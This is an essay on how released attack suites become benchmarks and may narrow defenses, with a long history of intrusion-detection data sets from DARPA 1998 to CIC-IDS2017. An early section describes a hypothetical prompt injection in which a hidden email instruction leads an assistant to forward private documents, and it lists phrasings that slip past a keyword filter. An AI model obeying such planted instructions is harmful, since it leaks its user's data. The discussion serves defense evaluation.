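# How Released Attack Suites Become Benchmarks, and What That Does to Defense Research

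## Attack suites, benchmarks and what it would mean for defenses to narrow

An attack suite is released code, prompts or recorded traffic that other people can use to run a set of attacks on their own systems. A benchmark is a fixed task, data set and score that many papers use to compare methods. In computer security and machine learning, attack suites often become benchmarks. A group publishes an attack and releases the material behind it, and later papers report how well their defenses work against that material. This happened to the network traffic used in the 1998 DARPA evaluation of intrusion detection software; to CleverHans, a library of attacks on image classifiers; and to AgentDojo, a suite of attacks on AI agents that handle email and similar tasks.

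When a released attack suite becomes a benchmark, readers can compare defenses tested against the same attacks. But people who know the attacks in advance may build narrower defenses, which stop those attacks and little else.

### An assistant that reads email

Suppose a company runs a language-model assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies. An attacker emails the user a message with a hidden instruction to forward private documents to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in data a model reads so that the model acts against its user's wishes. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer forbids. The company responds to the injection with a filter that scans incoming email and deletes anything suspicious. The filter is a defense, which is any change to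 a model or the system around it meant to make attacks fail.

Whether the filter works depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and a statement of those things is called a threat model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sets out the options in some detail. A white-box attacker sees the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries. One attacker may be free to write any email, while another has to tamper with an existing invoice without making it look odd. The paper also considers who goes first. An attack is static if the attacker fixes it before the defense exists and never alters it in response, and adaptive if the attacker studies the filter and designs a message to get past it.

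Researchers usually score a defense by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. But the share of which attempts? Take a defended system D, a list of k attacks a₁ … aₖ, and n test cases x₁ … xₙ, which here are ordinary emails into which the attacker's text goes. Let s(D, a, x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on case x and 0 if it fails. The ASR over a fixed list is a plain average:

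ASR-fixed(D) = (1 / kn) · Σⱼ Σᵢ s(D, aⱼ, xᵢ)

An attacker who has seen the defense has no reason to average. That attacker searches the set T of all attacks the threat model allows, and keeps the best:

ASR-worst(D) = max over a in T of (1 / n) · Σᵢ s(D, a, xᵢ)

If the list lies inside T, the worst-case ASR is at least as high as the ASR on the fixed list, because a maximum is never below an average. Researchers usually can't compute the worst case exactly because T is too large to search, but each attack they try gives a lower bound on it. A high measured ASR therefore establishes a weakness, but if the ASR is low, we know only that these particular attacks failed.

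In a hypothetical example, a research group releases a suite of four injection phrasings: a blunt command, a forged notice from an administrator, a claimed emergency, and a command in a foreign language. Each is tried on 50 emails, and 120 of the 200 attempts succeed against the undefended assistant, for an ASR of 60%. The company's filter matches the vocabulary of the four phrasings and reduces the ASR to 0%. Then someone writes a fifth phrasing, which presents the instruction as a routine item in meeting notes. It succeeds in 45 of 50 cases, the same rate as without the filter, so the worst-case ASR is at least 90%. Adding this phrasing to the suite would raise the fixed ASR to only 18% (45 of 250), and the filter would still look like a large improvement.

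The 0% in this example is accurate for attackers who copy phrasings from the published suite and never check whether they still work, and a company may well face many of those. It doesn't measure how the defense performs against more determined attackers. A low ASR of either kind also doesn't make a defense usable, because a filter that deletes every email would score 0% on both formulas. Papers therefore also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks a defended system still completes when nobody attacks it.

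### Why other researchers take up a released suite

Building good attacks takes different work from building defenses, and a released suite spares the defender most of it. Similarly, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that more people can afford to take part in research when well-resourced institutions pay to create data sets.

A shared attack suite also makes defenses easier to compare. If one paper reports an ASR of 5% on its own attacks and another reports 10% on different attacks, nobody can tell which defense is better. Worse, researchers who design the attacks on their own defense have a strong incentive to make them weak, which they can't do if they use a shared suite.

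Finally, reviewers can make a well-known suite compulsory by asking for results on it, even if no one has decided that it measures the right thing. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) says that most machine learning researchers are eventually criticized for not evaluating their method on a particular data set. Authors learn to use the benchmarks reviewers expect. The paper's example is GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed an improvement to pretrained language models had used it. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which favors certain model designs, and it is far from obvious that language understanding consists mostly of relating texts.

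This matters more for attack suites than for most data sets because people often build attack suites for another purpose. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a benchmark for predictive models: a learning problem, data in separate training and evaluation sets, a metric and a public ranking. Someone who releases an attack to prove that a weakness exists may supply only some data, and later users add the rest by convention. The data may also consist largely of attacks that worked on whatever systems the makers had at hand. Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, argues that a data set of only one system's failures may help compare the robustness of a known group of models, but is "unfixably broken" as a way of creating benchmark test sets.

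### The common task tradition

Shared tests with a common score are much older than any of these suites. In a history of data science, the statistician Donoho credits them with most of machine learning's achievements. Following the linguist Mark Liberman, Donoho calls the arrangement the common task framework and gives it three ingredients: public training data, competitors who all try to learn the same prediction rule from it, and a referee who automatically scores each rule on test data the competitors cannot see.

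The common task framework grew out of distrust of machine translation research. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs judged the field to be full of "glamor and deceit", and his verdict nearly ended American funding for it. By the late 1980s DARPA, the US defense research agency, had adopted the framework as a way to resume funding. The standards agency NIST prepared the hidden test data and acted as referee. DARPA later used variants for speaker identification, fingerprint recognition, information retrieval and other problems, and Donoho traces the voice recognition in today's phones to this style of research. According to Liberman, error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they level off.

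So the tradition gives a good reason to use common tests, which let funders and rivals see through exaggerated claims. But its third element was a referee who kept the test data hidden. A released attack suite has no such referee, so the defender can read every attack before building a defense. Ordinary machine learning stopped hiding its test data too. As Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, statisticians prescribed locking test sets away, but practitioners put them on the internet. According to textbook theory, this should have made the results unreliable.

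### What happened to ordinary benchmarks

Whole fields crowded onto a few data sets, as some had feared. Koch and colleagues used records from Papers With Code, a community-run catalog, to count which data sets papers used in 133 areas of machine learning. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if an area's papers use all its data sets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median area scored 0.60. An area with four data sets, one used seven times and the others once each, would also score 0.60 under the study's small-sample correction. Between 2015 and 2020 the coefficient rose by 0.113, after adjustment for the size and age of each area, though the trend was weaker in language research. Data sets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

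These counts of use do not show that the crowding did harm, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. They consider some concentration healthy, because a community has to work with a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is any good, and because some data are too expensive or too private for more than a few institutions to collect.

The other fear was overfitting through reuse. Suppose researchers score k models on a test set of n examples. If they choose all the models beforehand, the largest error in the scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). If they can choose each model after seeing earlier scores, the worst-case error grows as √(k / n), which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as exponentially worse in k. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 models, ignoring constants, the errors are about 3 and 32 percentage points respectively. *Preserving Statistical Validity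 in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to apparent evidence of such overfitting on the competition platform Kaggle, where scores on the reused test set were often better than scores on data used once.

Surprisingly, researchers seem to have overfitted little to the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Later models would have gained little on the new tests if researchers had been fitting them to the old images. The accuracy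 drop seems best explained by the new images being slightly harder. It disappeared on ImageNet when Recht and colleagues chose only the images that human labelers recognized most readily. They note that their method would miss overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on new images equally.

To look beyond two benchmarks, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle shows contestants their score on one part of the test data during the contest and uses the other part only for the final ranking, so the gap between the two scores estimates overfitting. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the two scores tracked each other closely. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest of these, the gap was at most about one percentage point. The competitions with more overfitting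 tended to have problems with their data. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and another had around 4,000 examples from the brain recordings of just seven people.

### Why an opponent changes the picture

These findings don't settle the matter for attack suites. Freiesleben and Zezulka name three conditions that together justify inferring performance on new data from a benchmark score. The evaluation data should be independent of the models, they should be independent random samples from a single distribution, and there should be enough of them. Weaker versions are sometimes sufficient, but a released attack suite strains all three conditions. The filter's designer has read the attacks, so the suite is not independent of the filter. Nobody sampled the attacks at random from future attacks, and an attacker who reacts to the filter will change what those future attacks are. The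 suite may also contain too little variety. The 200 attempts in the invented example contain only four different ideas, much as the 4,000 recordings in the Kaggle contest came from only seven brains.

Gilmer and colleagues explain why it matters so much whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An attack procedure that ignores the defense produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train a model to recognize them, which is a standard and often easy machine learning problem. If the procedure depends on the defense, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

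Researchers' explanations for why reusing ordinary benchmarks has led to little overfitting also fit attack suites badly. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that competing models resemble each other, so a thousand of them amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tries. Recht and colleagues add that reuse does damage only if researchers can pick models whose test scores differ a lot from their true performance, and the usual way of training image classifiers may produce few such models. A filter written by someone consulting the list of attacks is such a model. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers, but an attack attempt has only two outcomes.

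The usefulness of a score also depends on what it is used for. Hardt concludes that in the ImageNet years, rankings carried over from one data set to another but absolute scores did not. Rankings are enough for choosing between two classifiers. But a company deciding whether to give an assistant access to its documents needs to know the absolute failure rate, because the best of ten defenses may still fail nine times in ten.

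Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, shows how an attacker can drive up a classifier's error rate using only ordinary images. In the example, a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong. An attacker with 10,000 tries submits ordinary images until one fails, which takes 50 tries on average, and then submits that same image 9,950 more times, bringing the error rate to 99.51%. To keep that rate down to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in ten thousand. Goodfellow uses this example to criticize robust accuracy, the standard score for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack. The attacker can choose the worst change to each image, but the images themselves are drawn at random, so even this fairly demanding measure falls short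 of the true worst case.

Goodfellow acknowledges that average success rates are sometimes useful. Someone who wears specially patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system at a guarded door risks arrest at every attempt. A low average success rate deters that attacker, unless they can buy a copy of the system and practice at home. The value of a fixed-list ASR therefore depends on how easily and safely the attacker can try again. Someone sending emails to an automated assistant can try again with almost no effort or risk.

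### Signs of narrowing, and signs against it

This shows that shared attack suites could narrow defenses, and that the reassurance we have about ordinary benchmarks does not extend to them. It does not show that defenses have narrowed as a result. Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that they have.

The most direct sign that defenses have narrowed is that their scores collapse under new attacks. But scores can also collapse because the new attack is stronger, just as the new ImageNet images were harder. Researchers can adapt the comparison that Recht and colleagues made between models, plotting each defense's score on the old suite against its score on the new attack, to help distinguish these explanations. If the defenses that did better on the suite also do better on the new attack, the suite was measuring something real, even if every score falls. If years of improvement on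 the suite bring no improvement against other attacks, the defenses only got better at beating the suite.

Another sign of narrowing would be defenses that respond to features of the listed attacks unrelated to the harm, as the invented filter responded to vocabulary. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) surveys experiments in which language researchers removed part of the question from reading and reasoning tests, so that a human could do little more than guess. Models still did well because they had found cues in the way people wrote the data. Researchers can test a filter similarly by removing the harmful request from a listed attack and checking whether the filter still flags the wording around it. They can then check whether it flags the harmful request without that wording.

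Finally, other threats would get little study. This can be measured by counting papers rather than successes, to see whether researchers study the dangers that real systems face or the attacks that come with code. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that most papers on defenses for image classifiers studied tiny changes to images in abstract games that matched no specific security concern. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing, by contrast, evade detection by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. Neglect is the hardest of the three to attribute to a benchmark, since researchers may have favored small changes for scientific reasons and would perhaps have studied them anyway.

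If attack suites do not narrow defenses, then defenses that do well on a suite should keep most of their advantage when outsiders who have studied them attack with new methods, without giving up much benign utility. Their success should also survive changes of wording, language or format, and researchers should move on to other threats once a suite stops distinguishing good defenses from bad ones. Critics of benchmarks tend to leave out a further test, which is to examine defenses whose developers used no shared suite and wrote their own attacks. If those defenses fail against new attacks just as often, the problem is weak testing in general, and removing the shared suite would only make the failures harder to see.

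## 1998 to 2026: intrusion detection data sets from DARPA to CIC-IDS2017

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that flags attacks in network traffic or computer logs. Some systems search for signatures, which are patterns written for each known attack. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn what ordinary activity looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Testing either kind requires recordings of both attacks and ordinary traffic, but organizations rarely release such recordings because they contain people's emails and passwords. Much of the early testing therefore used private data, and *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) points out that outsiders generally could not reproduce the results.

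### A simulated air base

In 1998 and 1999 DARPA paid MIT Lincoln Laboratory to test the intrusion detection systems it was funding. The laboratory built a small isolated network to simulate a fictional Air Force base called Eyrie. Programs on this network imitated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers as they browsed websites, exchanged mail and logged in to other machines. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) explains that the laboratory matched several features of this traffic to measurements from a real base, including its rise and fall over the working day and how often people mistyped their passwords. Because the base was simulated, the laboratory could attack it without disrupting real operations and release the recordings without exposing anyone's mail.

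The laboratory then attacked its own network, mostly with automated scripts. In 1999 it launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against a router and four computers running Unix or Windows NT. The attacks probed the network for weak points, knocked out services, gave outsiders access to a machine, gave ordinary users an administrator's powers, or copied secret files.

Eight research groups entered 18 systems in 1999. The laboratory gave them three weeks of training data with the attacks marked, then two weeks of unmarked test data. For each alarm, the groups reported the date, the time, the victim's address and a score for how certain the system was. An alarm counted as a detection if it named the right machine at a time during the attack or within 60 seconds of it. The laboratory compared detection rates at no more than ten false alarms a day and counted only the attacks each system's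 designers had said it should detect.

The laboratory's primary aim for the test, quoted in McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, was to "drive iterative performance improvements in participating systems" by revealing their strengths and weaknesses. The laboratory also wanted to supply shared data, which Lippmann and colleagues expected to focus effort on hard technical problems and help newcomers enter the field. In these two rounds, intrusion detection had all the parts of the common task framework, including a referee who kept the test attacks hidden.

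In 1999, the best system in each category detected an average of 72% of old attacks, those carried over unaltered from 1998, but only 19% of new ones. Every system missed all instances of ten of the 58 attack types. Lippmann and colleagues found that rules written for old attacks often did not fit new ones, and that some systems never examined the part of the traffic where the new attack appeared.

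The laboratory had also redesigned some of its 1998 attacks to get past the network-monitoring systems it had tested that year, for example by disguising the keywords those systems looked for. This comes close to an adaptive attack, and network-monitoring systems detected the disguised versions much less often. The changes were not designed to evade systems that read the victim computer's own audit log, and those systems still detected the attacks well on the one machine that kept a detailed log.

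The gap between 72% and 19% arose partly because signature detectors are narrow, since each rule describes something its author has seen. Some of the misses were also deliberate. According to McHugh, the organizers had told participants to concentrate on algorithms rather than on writing a complete set of signatures, so some groups left out protocols and rules they could have added. The benchmark should not be blamed for the gap, since the field had used the data for only about a year.

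After the evaluations, MIT Lincoln Laboratory made the hidden test public. It offers the recordings for download with a list of every attack in the two test weeks, so researchers can now score their own detectors. But the laboratory did not release the scripts that ran the attacks. Other researchers could run a new detector on the recorded attacks, but they could not easily vary an attack or launch it again in response to a defense. The released suite therefore contained only static attacks, although the laboratory had begun to adapt its own.

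### KDD Cup 99 turns the recordings into a table

The recordings were hard to use for anyone who didn't work on networks, because a researcher had to reassemble millions of packets into connections between computers and decide what to measure about each one. Stolfo, Fan and colleagues (1999), in *KDD Cup 1999 Data*, did this work in advance for a data-mining contest. They turned the 1998 recordings into a table with one row for each connection. Each row has 41 features and a label, which is either "normal" or the name of an attack. The features include the length of the connection, the number of failed logins, and how many other connections went to the same machine in the previous two seconds. The training table has about 4.9 million rows and 24 types of attack, and the test table adds 14 more types.

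In this form, intrusion detection became an ordinary classification problem. The UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning* describes the task as building a classifier to tell "bad" connections from "good" ones. A machine-learning researcher could attempt that with general-purpose software and no knowledge of networks, which is probably the main reason the table spread widely. Twenty-five teams or individuals entered the original contest. The table is still easy to get. The UCI repository provides a few lines of Python that load it, and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, includes it in its data set catalog.

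In 2003 Mahoney and Chan cited 17 publications that had tested systems on the DARPA data, not counting work on the KDD table. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, published by Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues in 2009, called the table the most widely used data set for evaluating anomaly detectors. The paper also noted that few commercial products used anomaly detection and that practitioners still considered it immature, even though several machine-learning methods had reported detection rates of 98% with false alarm rates of 1%.

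The table's format also limited what researchers could contribute. Those who used it had to accept its 41 features and could only propose a better classifier, while those who worked from the recordings could also invent new ways of observing traffic, such as following an attack across several sessions. Tavallaee and colleagues observe that many researchers devised complex learning methods to raise their accuracy on this one table. This is a fairly clear case of a benchmark influencing research, though machine-learning researchers might have built these classifiers anyway, since building classifiers is their usual work.

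The conversion also introduced errors that were hard to find. The table omits each connection's time, addresses and port numbers, and its makers did not publish their scripts, so for years nobody could trace a row back to the original traffic. In 2018, Al Tobi and Duncan compared the table with the original data in *KDD 1999 generation faults*. The training table has 3.9 million attack connections, while the laboratory's own lists for the same weeks have fewer than 1.9 million. For the flooding attack smurf, the table has 2.8 million connections and the lists have about 250,000. The excess connections may be duplicates, or the conversion may have counted each packet of a certain kind as a separate connection. For another attack, though, only 264 of 10,498 connections reached the table.

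### McHugh's objections

McHugh, of Carnegie Mellon University, published the first major critique of the evaluations in 2000. It mostly concerned the 1998 round, and one of its main criticisms was of the background traffic. A false alarm rate measured on simulated traffic is meaningful only if real traffic would set off about as many false alarms, and McHugh found no published evidence that anyone had checked this. The simulation also seemed to have left out the garbage that real networks carry, such as malformed packets and spontaneous floods from badly written software. Its data rates were low too. McHugh estimated them at a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with supposedly hundreds of workstations, while one building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged around 500 kilobits per second.

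According to Lippmann and colleagues, the laboratory designed details of the traffic, such as how often certain words appeared in messages, to give false alarm rates similar to those of a detector the Air Force already used. But traffic designed around one detector that looks for words may not give realistic false alarm rates for an anomaly detector that looks at packet headers. Lippmann and colleagues themselves warned that their false alarm rates might not represent rates at any real site.

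Another objection was that the laboratory classified attacks by the attacker's goal, which is of little help to someone building a detector. The category "denial of service", for instance, includes attacks that crash a machine with one malformed packet and attacks that flood a mail server. These produce almost entirely different traffic, so a detection rate for the whole category gives a developer little idea of what to fix. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The four categories had roughly similar numbers of attacks, although probes were by far the most common in practice, so an overall detection rate could not predict performance in the field.

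McHugh's first objection to the scoring was that false alarm rates had no common denominator. If one detector classifies every packet and another classifies every session, the same number of false alarms gives them different rates. The laboratory later reported false alarms per day instead, but that number depends on how busy the network is. McHugh estimated that it might be ten to a hundred times higher on a network carrying megabits per second.

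Even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm the people who read the alarms, as McHugh showed with an example based on work by Stefan Axelsson. DARPA's goal was a rate of 0.1%. Suppose a detector makes a million decisions, 20 of which concern real intrusions, and it catches all 20. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms are false.

McHugh also describes how the scoring influenced what detectors reported. The laboratory wanted to draw a curve showing how each system traded detections against false alarms, which requires graded scores. Many of the systems either matched a pattern or did not, so they produced only zeros and ones. Before the 1999 round, the organizers asked for graded scores. In the discussion, someone suggested that a detector recognizing an attack in four steps should report 25% confidence after the first step, 50% after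 the second, and so on. McHugh thought this was plainly wrong, because a half-completed pattern does not mean that an attack is 50% likely. The suggestion makes sense only as a way to fit the scoring method.

The recordings were the only substantial public data of their kind, and people outside the DARPA program had already started to use them. McHugh warned that they might therefore have "a lasting impact on the way IDS systems are constructed", whether or not performance on them was related to performance on real networks. McHugh cited the experience of Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on spotting words in recorded speech. Moshier had compared techniques on a shared set of recordings and found the results generally invalid, because a different set changed the outcome. The results became stable only when the set was much larger.

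McHugh's critique also reported that several researchers credited much of their progress to the program, especially its data, while others complained of spending a third to a half of their effort on evaluation work that had little or no benefit to them. McHugh accepted the main result that systems were very poor at detecting new attacks, a conclusion that hardly depended on the background traffic or the scoring.

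### A detector that reads one byte

McHugh had argued mainly from the published descriptions of the data. Mahoney and Chan examined the data itself and built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It checks one byte of each packet sent to open a connection and ignores everything else. In training, it records which values of that byte occur. In testing, it raises an alarm when a new value appears, unless another new value appeared in the past minute.

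Mahoney and Chan's detector, which used the third byte of the sender's address, caught 79 of the 177 attacks visible in the 1999 test traffic, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server, the same detector caught none of the attacks.

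The explanation lay in how the traffic was simulated. In the attack-free training weeks, outside connections came from only 29 addresses. The university server received connections from 24,924, more than half of which first appeared in the second half of the recording. An unfamiliar address therefore usually meant an attack at the simulated base, though on a real web server it is usually a new visitor. Another clue to an attack was a counter in each packet that falls by one at every router. It was often 126 or 253 in attack packets and 127 or 254 in most ordinary ones, probably because the laboratory had generated the attacks and the background traffic on different machines.

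Serious detectors, including Mahoney and Chan's own, had picked up the same clues. Their system LERAD learns rules from traffic, such as which values normally appear together. With up to 100 false alarms allowed, it caught 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 after they mixed in real traffic. Unfamiliar addresses contributed most to 26 of the 87 detections and to none of the 30. Mahoney and Chan also judged whether each detection made sense given how the attack works, using criteria they admit are somewhat subjective. The share that made sense rose from 56% to 83% with real traffic mixed in.

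LERAD was responding to features unrelated to the harm, which is one of the signs of narrowing. It learned to exploit the simulation without anyone intending it, from data in which the sender's address happened to give attacks away, and its developers saw good scores. But artifacts explain only part of the fall from 87 to 30 detections. The number of sensible detections also fell, from 49 to 25, partly because real traffic is more varied, which makes attacks harder to pick out. The real traffic came from a single university department, so the exact figures would differ elsewhere.

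Mahoney and Chan wanted to keep using the data, which had been expensive to make. They thought the attacks were mostly realistic and the background traffic was the problem, so they recommended mixing in real traffic. But researchers who followed this advice had to find their own traffic and usually could not publish it, so their results were again hard to compare.

### The call to stop, and a partial repair

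In 2007 Terry Brugger wrote an open letter to the data-mining community, *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*. Data-mining researchers had kept using the KDD table after many security researchers had given up on the DARPA data behind it. Part of the evidence was that numerous security researchers had told Brugger they would reject any paper that relied only on the DARPA data. Respectable data-mining journals and conferences were still publishing such work, and the letter lists five recent examples. Brugger asked all researchers to stop using the table, the websites that hosted it to post a warning, and reviewers to mark down or reject papers that relied on it alone.

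The letter claims somewhat more than its evidence supports. It says that all malicious packets in the DARPA data carried the telltale counter values, but Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector caught only 24 of 177 attacks when it watched that counter. The letter also treats the KDD table as broken because its source was. Tavallaee and colleagues reply that the artifacts Mahoney and Chan found do not affect the table, since none of its 41 features records the counter, the sender's address or the other fields concerned. After testing Snort, a signature-based detector, on the DARPA data, Brugger and a colleague had concluded that the data could still show which attacks a system detects, but that false alarm results from it were meaningless.

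Tavallaee and colleagues found other problems in the table itself. About 78% of the training rows and 75% of the test rows were duplicates, most of them from attacks that generate huge numbers of identical connections. A classifier could therefore score well by handling a few common attacks, even if it missed the rare ones, which often do more harm. The table was also too easy to classify. The team trained seven standard learning methods three times each, with default settings, and all 21 resulting classifiers correctly labeled the same 98% of the training rows and 87% of the test rows. That left little room to show that a new method was better.

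Their repaired version, NSL-KDD, keeps one copy of each distinct row and then takes a sample that favors difficult rows. The sample includes nearly all the rows that few of the 21 classifiers got right, but only about 6% of the training rows that all of them got right. This leaves 125,973 training rows and 22,544 test rows, few enough for researchers to use all of them instead of each choosing a different sample. The repair changed a ranking in one case. A support vector machine had scored only 65% on the original test, largely because it misjudged one type of row that occurred very often. It was the only one of the seven methods to score higher on the new test, where that row appears once.

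NSL-KDD's harder sample can separate methods more clearly, but it keeps the same simulated traffic, old attacks and choice of features. Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledge that it still has some of the problems McHugh described. Al Tobi and Duncan object even to the removal of duplicates. Without times and addresses, two identical rows may be the same connection entered twice, or two real connections between different machines on different days. NSL-KDD also measures difficulty by the results of 21 particular classifiers, so Bowman's complaint about test sets built from particular systems' failures applies to some extent.

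### "Nothing else was public"

Researchers who kept using these data said they had no alternative. Tavallaee and colleagues justify NSL-KDD by the lack of public data sets. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) describe the DARPA data as widely used even though researchers knew about its artifacts. In *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set*, Engen, Vincent and Phalp (2011) also attribute the continued use of the KDD table to the lack of alternatives. They add that critics had largely ignored the many findings based on it, and that some disagreements among those findings arose because researchers had used different subsets in different ways.

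The reply was largely true. Mahoney and Chan had looked for alternatives and found public archives of real traffic, but the owners had removed the packet contents to protect users' privacy, including much of what a detector needs. According to Al Tobi and Duncan, new data sets began to appear only around 2012. Without shared data, each group would have gone back to testing on private recordings that nobody else could check.

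But a lack of alternatives excuses using the data only for claims it can support. If one signature detector catches more of the recorded attacks than another, that is a fair finding about those attacks. A claim that an anomaly detector will catch future attacks with 1% false alarms needs realistic background traffic, which the data didn't have. Researchers also kept using flawed data sets after alternatives became available. Zaro's 2026 paper on CIC-IDS2017 still warns researchers to use corrected data and remove duplicates, and NSL-KDD still circulates even though its original download page has disappeared. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute that catalogs such data sets, directs readers to an unofficial copy in someone's personal code repository.

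### Known attacks and new ones

Most papers on the KDD table classify connections into known kinds, but the original hope for machine learning in this field was to find attacks that nobody had seen. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, credits Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson with an early explanation of why machine learning struggles to do this, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that learning algorithms are much better at recognizing activity similar to what they have seen before than at finding activity unlike any of it. A classifier trained on port scans and password guessing learns how those attacks differ from ordinary traffic, but another kind of attack may differ in a way the classifier had no reason to learn.

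How much this matters depends on how much new attacks differ from known ones. In describing the KDD table, Tavallaee and colleagues note that some experts believe most novel attacks are variants of known ones, whose signatures may be enough to catch them. If so, a detector that does well on a list of known attacks should do fairly well in practice. The 1999 evaluation offered little support for this view, since the attacks that systems missed were the new and disguised ones. But the evaluation included few new attack types, and its detectors date from 1999.

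Anomaly detectors are supposed to avoid the problem because they learn only from ordinary traffic. Mahoney and Chan argued that old attacks are good enough for testing them, since an anomaly detector has no information about any attack, old or new. But a developer who keeps adjusting a detector and rerunning it against the same 177 attacks passes on information about those attacks through the choice of features and thresholds, even if the detector never trains on them.

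### CIC-IDS2017 and its corrections

CIC-IDS2017 was one of the data sets meant to replace the old ones. Ali Ghorbani of the University of New Brunswick helped create both it and the older NSL-KDD. It covers five days of recorded traffic, including password guessing, port scans, a botnet (infected machines under remote control), and attacks on websites. Like the KDD table, it describes traffic in rows of numerical features, but each row describes a flow, which is roughly one exchange between two computers. According to Zaro, it is still one of the most used benchmarks for detecting attacks in network traffic.

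Researchers also found errors in CIC-IDS2017, in work that Zaro summarizes. In 2021 Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen reported systematic mistakes in how the makers' software had grouped packets into flows and labeled them, and released corrected data. In 2022 Liu and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, measured how common such errors were in CIC-IDS2017 and a later data set, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and released improved versions of both. Lanvin and colleagues then found that the errors substantially changed reported detection performance. For several years, therefore, researchers had been comparing detectors partly on how well they reproduced incorrect labels.

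Zaro removed 384,774 of the improved version's 2.1 million usable flows, all but 28 of them because they exactly duplicated another flow with the same label. That is 18%, much less than the 78% in the KDD training table. Al Tobi and Duncan's objection applies here too, because Zaro had already dropped the times and addresses, so some of these duplicates may have been separate events. Removing them is probably still the safer choice for a test of machine learning, because identical rows could otherwise end up in both the training and the test data.

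### Holding out a family of attacks

Zaro used the corrected data to test how well detectors recognize a family of attacks missing from their training data. Zaro had originally planned to create artificial "new" attacks by altering and blending known ones, and left families out of training only to check that the artificial attacks behaved like truly new ones. They didn't, and the discrepancy became the subject of the paper.

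Zaro tested four detectors. A random forest and XGBoost combine the outputs of many decision trees. The other two are neural networks. The 1D-CNN slides small filters along the list of features, and the FT-Transformer adapts the design behind language models to tables. Each detector scored every flow, and Zaro set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would exceed it. Zaro repeated everything with five random seeds, which changed both the selection of flows and the starting state of the models.

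When all six attack families were in the training data, the detectors caught between 99.9% and 100% of attack flows. Zaro then removed one family at a time, retrained every detector on the other five, and measured how much of the missing family each one caught. The percentages below are averages over the five seeds.

| Family left out of training | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
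|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 5,000 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Distributed DoS | 5,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average of the six | | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

Every detector caught distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood one target, probably because it looks similar to ordinary denial of service, which was still in the training data. This fits the view that variants of known attacks are easy to catch. But the neural networks missed about 96% of the ordinary attacks when they had trained on the distributed ones.

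The four detectors were at most a tenth of a percentage point apart on known families, which the ordinary benchmark score measures, but the best caught more than three times as much as the worst on unknown families. Someone choosing a detector by the benchmark score would have had no reason to prefer the random forest.

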